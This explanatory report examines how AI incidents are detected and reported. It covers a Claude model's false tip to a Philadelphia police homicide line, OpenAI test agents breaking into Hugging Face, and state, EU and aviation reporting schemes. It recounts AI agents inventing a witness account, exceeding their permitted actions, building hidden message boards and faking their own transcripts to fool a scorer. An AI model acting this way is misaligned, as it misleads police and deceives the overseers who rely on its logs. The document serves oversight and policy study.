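ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved homicides. The model named the street from the case page, wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and asked police to get in touch if this was relevant.

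Anthropic had set Claude to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. Claude apparently treated a page that asks for tips as an invitation to make one up. Claude did not hack anything, and police found no evidence that anyone had gained unauthorised access to their systems.

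The department's system marked the tip as spam, for reasons officials did not explain, so it never reached detectives. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October and said it had discovered the incident on 28 September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) says the company was also preparing to disclose "other instances of unintended model behavior", so it probably found the tip while reviewing other things its models had done. Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) describes one of those instances, in which a model should have stopped before submitting forms to a government website, which Anthropic did not name, but submitted them.

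The police and Anthropic made the incident public on 9 October. Anthropic had also told the White House, and Reuters' *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026) reports that Anthropic had stopped the testing process. The police called the delay of more than two months unacceptable.

| | Hugging Face | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in began, or tip arrived | 11 July | 18 July |
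| Recipient recognised the problem | By 16 July | Not until Anthropic explained it |
| Developer discovered its own role | 20 July (9 days) | 28 September (72 days) |
| Developer told the recipient | 20 July | 7 October (81 days) |
| Public learned which company was responsible | 21 July | 9 October (83 days) |

Nearly all of the delay in Philadelphia came before Anthropic discovered the tip. The nine days it then took to tell the police are harder to excuse than they look in the table, because one phone call would have ensured that no detective was pursuing a witness who did not exist. But even a call on the day of the discovery would have come more than ten weeks after the tip. Anthropic could have saved far more time by automatically logging every form its test agents submitted and having someone read the log each week. It could also have run the test on copies of web pages, so that submitted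 forms did not reach anyone.

### What a tip line can recognise

The police had the message itself and the exact time it arrived, which was the best evidence anyone outside Anthropic had. They could not have recognised it as a sign of an AI system acting out of bounds, because nervous witnesses and nuisance correspondents also send the police vague messages. Hugging Face could recognise its intruder as a machine because it took thousands of actions in a weekend, which no human team does. The police had only a single polite paragraph, with no comparable sign that a machine had written it.

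The spam filter prevented any harm, but this is only mildly reassuring. If it caught the tip because of a technical detail in how the form arrived, it might catch the next one too. If it reacted to the vague wording, it may also discard tips from real witnesses who write the same way, and a better-written false tip could get through. The police would need to test the filter on known genuine tips to find out.

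Reuters described this as the first known case of a rogue AI apparently trying to pass a bogus tip to the authorities. Handling a single discarded message took the police almost no effort, and nobody has counted how many others have gone unnoticed. The concern is volume, because software can submit forms far faster than people can read them. Amazon's much simpler scanner sent the CyberTipline more than a million false reports in 2025.

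In a hypothetical example, people send a tip line 1,000 tips a month, of which ten are useful. AI systems then add 9,000 plausible false ones. A filter removes some of the AI-generated tips but also discards 5 percent of the tips from people.

| | Tips left to read | Useful tips left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only, no filter | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| AI tips added, no filter | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
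| Filter removes 95% of AI tips | 1,400 | 9.5 | 0.7% |
| Filter removes 50% of AI tips | 5,450 | 9.5 | 0.17% |

A good filter nearly restores the old precision but discards one useful tip every two months. If AI systems learn to write more like real witnesses, the police can either read several times as many tips or filter more aggressively and lose more of the useful ones.

A false tip that named someone would do more damage than Claude's, which named nobody and at worst would have wasted a detective's afternoon. A model that invented a suspect could send the police to an innocent person's home. If several copies of the model produced similar accounts, an investigator might think they came from independent witnesses.

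The threat of prosecution does not deter software either. Reuters notes that in Pennsylvania it is generally a misdemeanour for "a person" to knowingly give the police false information. That may discourage a hoaxer, but not a model completing an exercise. Developers are easier to influence, and they could make their agents identify themselves to every website they visit, so that a tip line could turn them away or put their messages in a separate queue. This would have been enough in Philadelphia, where nobody was trying to deceive the police. It would not stop someone who used an open-weight model to flood a tip line deliberately.

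A police officer who suspected that an AI system had written the tip would still have needed to know whom to tell, and the tip did not name the company whose model had sent it.

### Whether outsiders made a difference

The Hugging Face case better supports the view that outsiders are essential. Hugging Face caught the intrusion within days, while OpenAI missed it despite running the agents, storing their transcripts and receiving several alerts. OpenAI was also rather lucky to find out when it did. The alert of 19 July concerned attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI says those attacks were not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had not attacked that infrastructure, Hugging Face's investigation might have been the only one under way.

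Hugging Face could not, however, explain the attack. Its logs recorded what the agents did inside its systems, but only OpenAI's transcripts could show that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program. Without those transcripts, a victim might reasonably have suspected a criminal gang or a foreign government. In Philadelphia, the outsider noticed nothing.

Outsiders also did poorly at noticing a third set of cases. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that neither Anthropic nor any of the three had noticed at the time. The headline of Chan's (2026) *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* instead says that two of the three had not noticed, which implies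 that one had. With Hugging Face and Philadelphia included, an outsider recognised the problem first in one of five cases, or at most two.

Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, and there may be others that neither side has noticed. But these five suggest that outsiders are unreliable at detecting such incidents, and that even a developer with complete logs may not look at them until something prompts it to. Anthropic could have searched its test runs at any time, but did so only after another company's failure became public. Even if outsiders rarely notice anything, a single report can be very valuable if it leads several developers to search records they already have.

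Developers' logs also have limits as evidence. METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had around 1,300 long transcripts to review, so they used AI systems they described as often unreliable to do much of the reading. By comparison, Anthropic says its agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks. OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's findings, although METR says there were no important undisclosed redactions.

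The agents had also researched how to alter their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed the scoring software would read them. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful fakes, in which the recorded command was not the one the agent had run. All the fakes METR saw were small in scale. If later agents get better at this, a developer that relies on transcripts alone could reconstruct an incident wrongly.

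A victim's records are useful because they are stored on computers the developer does not run. They can still be tampered with, since the agents also got deep into Hugging Face's systems and left decoy activity there. But an agent trying to hide a break-in would have to change the developer's and the victim's records consistently. On 20 July, the two companies could check each other's findings, and the stolen credentials and the server name matched.

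## Official channels for reporting AI incidents

According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a proposal from the AI policy research institute GovAI, OpenAI notified European Union authorities after the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI did not have to report anything to California, its home state, although California was the first US state to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents. That law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect in January 2026 and also lets any member of the public file a report.

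### What California counts as an incident

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, gives four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
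2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is very high. The model must be likely to contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

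The first and third clauses therefore apply only when someone is injured or killed, and the second practically requires a disaster. Only the fourth can cover a near miss. None of them would have covered Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, because the law is mainly about what models do, not users who plan a shooting.

A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. Unlike a developer, a member of the public probably doesn't have lawyers to explain why an event meets the definition, and often can't know whether the model was in internal use.

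Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines start at discovery, so neither applies to an incident that a developer fails to discover because it doesn't read its logs. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police and another nine to report it. Even if the tip had qualified as a reportable incident, Anthropic would have met the 15-day deadline.

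### Three invented reports

| Report | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|
| A user's AI agent deletes years of files and lies about it | No |
| A company finds an unknown AI agent on its servers | Almost never, unless someone is hurt or the developer's records show deception |
| An employee sees a model switch off a monitor and hide the fact, but nothing else happens | Possibly |

The user's report fails because nobody was injured. The agent's lie doesn't help, since the fourth clause covers only deception of the developer.

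The company can see from its logs what the agent did on its servers. But its report also depends on whether the agent evaded the developer's monitoring to get there, which only the developer knows.

Hugging Face was in this position, and the case for applying the fourth clause is stronger than it first appears. OpenAI's agents had built a message board even though the company meant to isolate them, and some had faked their own transcripts. The statute excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly and reports that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program rather than its staff, or that a break-in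 of this size did not demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe.

The state sided with OpenAI. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office added that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

The employee has the best chance, but must judge whether the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is hard from one strange log entry. The employee also takes a personal risk, because SB 53 mainly protects whistleblowers whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. A programmer on another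 team who sees the same log may have to fall back on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law, and a near miss may not be a violation.

### What happens to a report in California

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential online portal where developers and the public submit reports. By law, the center must work closely with the State Threat Assessment System, as Counsel Stack, a legal reference site, shows. That system is California's network of fusion centers, so a report about an AI agent may go to an office that works closely with the analysts who handle SARs.

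The office must review reports from developers and "may" review reports from the public. The reporting section does not require it to tell anyone what happened to a report, and GAO found that a similar lack of feedback kept police officers from learning which SARs were useful.

The reports are exempt from public-records requests. The office can share them with legislators, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. Even the copies they receive may be redacted to protect what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025).

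There are no public figures on how many reports have arrived. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Because the law covers so little, even perfect compliance could produce no reports.

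The summary will contain anonymous, combined information about incidents the office has reviewed. If the office leaves most public reports unread, those reports may not appear in the summary, and outsiders will be unable to calculate what share of public reports were useful.

That share would be misleading anyway. Most of the 698 incidents that CLTR found in users' posts would not meet California's definition, including the highest-scoring one, an attack on a volunteer programmer. If all 698 users had written to the state instead, nearly every report would have counted as a false positive, even if it was accurate. Banks have the opposite problem because the law requires them to report mere suspicion, and they file millions of reports a year.

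### Attempts to widen the definition

In August, OpenAI proposed broadening SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but not the false tip in Philadelphia, which did not bypass any security controls.

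A rule based on broken security would also have missed another Anthropic case. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Officials processed none of them. Such cases are as clear a sign as a hack that a model has left its test environment.

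In September, Governor Gavin Newsom issued State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which directed officials to study a wider change: adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which include expanded incident reporting. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

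If the new definition covers any action that an operator did not intend, developers may have to report thousands of trivial errors. A list of observable events would be easier to apply. It could include a model reaching the internet from a closed test, using a credential nobody gave it, or sending something to an outside organisation. An engineer could check for each of these without estimating the chance of 50 deaths.

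### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 had a lower threshold for reporting than California's SB 53. It covered, for example, a model acting without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of severe harm. The governor then negotiated a text closer to SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, says that California's law inspired those in New York and Illinois.

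A shorter deadline helps only after someone has discovered the problem. If a 72-hour rule had covered the Philadelphia tip, the police would have heard by 1 October instead of 7 October, removing six of the 81 days.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Large frontier developers | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
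| Main trigger | Death, injury, disaster or dangerous deception | Similar to California | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Who reads the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the financial regulator | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes national authorities |

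The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice that many of them have signed sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, which may explain why OpenAI notified the EU about an event that it did not have to report to California.

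The code also suggests that companies look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, since outsiders may notice a problem first. But GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. The authorities may therefore receive an account written entirely by the company whose model caused the incident.

The AI Office opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model provider can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously, in any official EU language. The office can ask follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox without learning the reporter's identity. This is an advantage over an ordinary anonymous tip, because a report's usefulness often depends on a missing detail. However, the tool is not open to people without a professional connection to the provider,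 such as a user whose agent has deleted his files or most victims of a break-in.

### Databases built from news stories

The AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors combine accounts of the same event into one entry. It has no legal threshold that would exclude near misses. But most of its entries rest on news articles, so an event usually has to interest a journalist to be included. The OECD's incident monitor has the same limitation because it finds incidents by automatically scanning the news.

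News coverage can reverse the apparent importance of two problems. Suppose journalists cover half of all harmful deepfakes but only one in 50 serious failures of AI agents at work. A database with 100 deepfakes and ten workplace failures would then reflect

100 / 0.5 = 200 deepfakes, and 10 / 0.02 = 500 workplace failures.

These databases are good for finding examples but bad for estimating rates. They also cannot prompt a response to an incident that is still secret. For example, Anthropic's three intrusions into other organisations could enter a news-based database only after the company had disclosed them.

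### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the reports. The result, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), works like this:

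1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes an unsafe event to NASA. Nobody needs to have been hurt.
2. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may telephone the reporter for more detail.
3. NASA removes the name and returns that part of the form, which the reporter can keep as proof of having filed.
4. NASA alerts the FAA or others to urgent hazards. It adds many reports to a public database and discusses some in a monthly newsletter.

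The protection from penalties is limited. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will waive the penalty if he reported the violation to NASA within ten days, it was inadvertent, and he has no other violation in the past five years. Crimes and accidents get no protection. A pilot who drifts into restricted airspace therefore has a selfish reason to report it promptly.

ASRS now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and more than two million in total so far. The evidence that it made flying safer is weaker than its reputation suggests. Many reports have led to a corrected chart or a clearer procedure, and fatal airline accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s. But airlines also adopted terrain warnings, collision-avoidance equipment and better training over the same period, and nobody has convincingly separated the effects of these changes from those of ASRS. NASA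 warns that voluntary reports cannot show how often a problem occurs.

Collecting reports of near misses does not ensure that anyone acts on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators found 85 very close encounters between helicopters and commercial planes at that airport in records from roughly the previous three years.

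### Where the comparison with AI fails

Pilots are experts who know what normal flight looks like. They can also lose their licences, so the offer of a waived penalty gives them a reason to report. Most AI users lack comparable expertise and have no penalty to avoid, so offering them immunity would achieve little. The closest equivalents to pilots are AI developers' own engineers, outside safety testers, and security staff at companies that AI agents have attacked.

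Removing names from reports also protects anonymity better in aviation than in AI. The US has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so an account of a misread altimeter rarely identifies anyone. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so many people in the industry would recognize the source of a report about 1,200 test agents sharing a message board.

Near misses are easier to define in aviation than in AI, because investigators can measure the distance between two planes. An AI agent that scans a network may be about to attack it or may be doing what its user asked. Unlike an altimeter, an AI agent may also try to hide its errors.

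Some parts of ASRS would still work for AI incidents. An engineer is more likely to admit that he ignored an alert if his account goes to a neutral body that can't fine his employer. If a newsletter had described, without names, the message board that OpenAI's staff found in June, it might have helped their colleagues who handled the July server crash, as well as other companies.

### Proposals and objections

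*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study behind SB 53, recommended collecting reports of harm after a model's release. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) focused on flaws that outside testers find. It proposed a standard report form, legal protection for testers who act in good faith, and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every developer whose model might share the flaw. Sharing reports this way matters because a trick that defeats one chatbot often defeats several. The centre is also the most useful of the three proposals for a user who does not know whom to tell.

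In a proposal made after the break-ins of 2026, GovAI argues that existing rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that anyone independent investigates them, or that other companies learn from them. The public heard about the recent cases from researchers, government evaluators, AI firms and the companies that were breached. In aviation, ASRS was never meant to replace crash investigations, which are carried out by a separate agency that can demand evidence. METR, by contrast, looked into the Hugging Face attack on terms it had agreed with OpenAI.

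Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that laws like New York's cover too few systems. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that AI models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from device to device. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving less powerful models. If someone has downloaded and altered such a model, its original developer probably won't know about an incident, so only a channel that takes victims' reports seriously could help.

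No settled federal channel fills these gaps. Hoefer reports that in October the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the firms that have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with one another. This arrangement does not include police departments that receive odd tips, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of how it works unclear.

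A broader channel could create a lot of work. If one in 10,000 of a billion AI users filed a single report a year, the office would receive 100,000 reports, about as many as ASRS, from people with much less expertise. Singer and colleagues say that how incident information is triaged is one of the design choices that will shape California's approach for years. Software could group the public's reports so that experts read only clusters and outliers, while a person reads every report from an engineer or an attacked company.

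Companies also have a fair argument for secrecy, since a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat it. This justifies delaying or removing technical details until developers have fixed the flaw, but not hiding how many incidents occurred or how long each went unnoticed, because neither figure would help an attacker.

The risk of false reports has become a more serious objection since ASRS began. A rival could invent an incident, and an AI system could submit thousands of false reports. NASA's method of asking for a name, calling the reporter and then deleting the name would stop many of these, but it is slow. Checking the developer's logs could often establish more quickly whether a report is true. But SB 53's reporting section gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand those logs, so the office might have to rely on the developer's account of what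 they contain.
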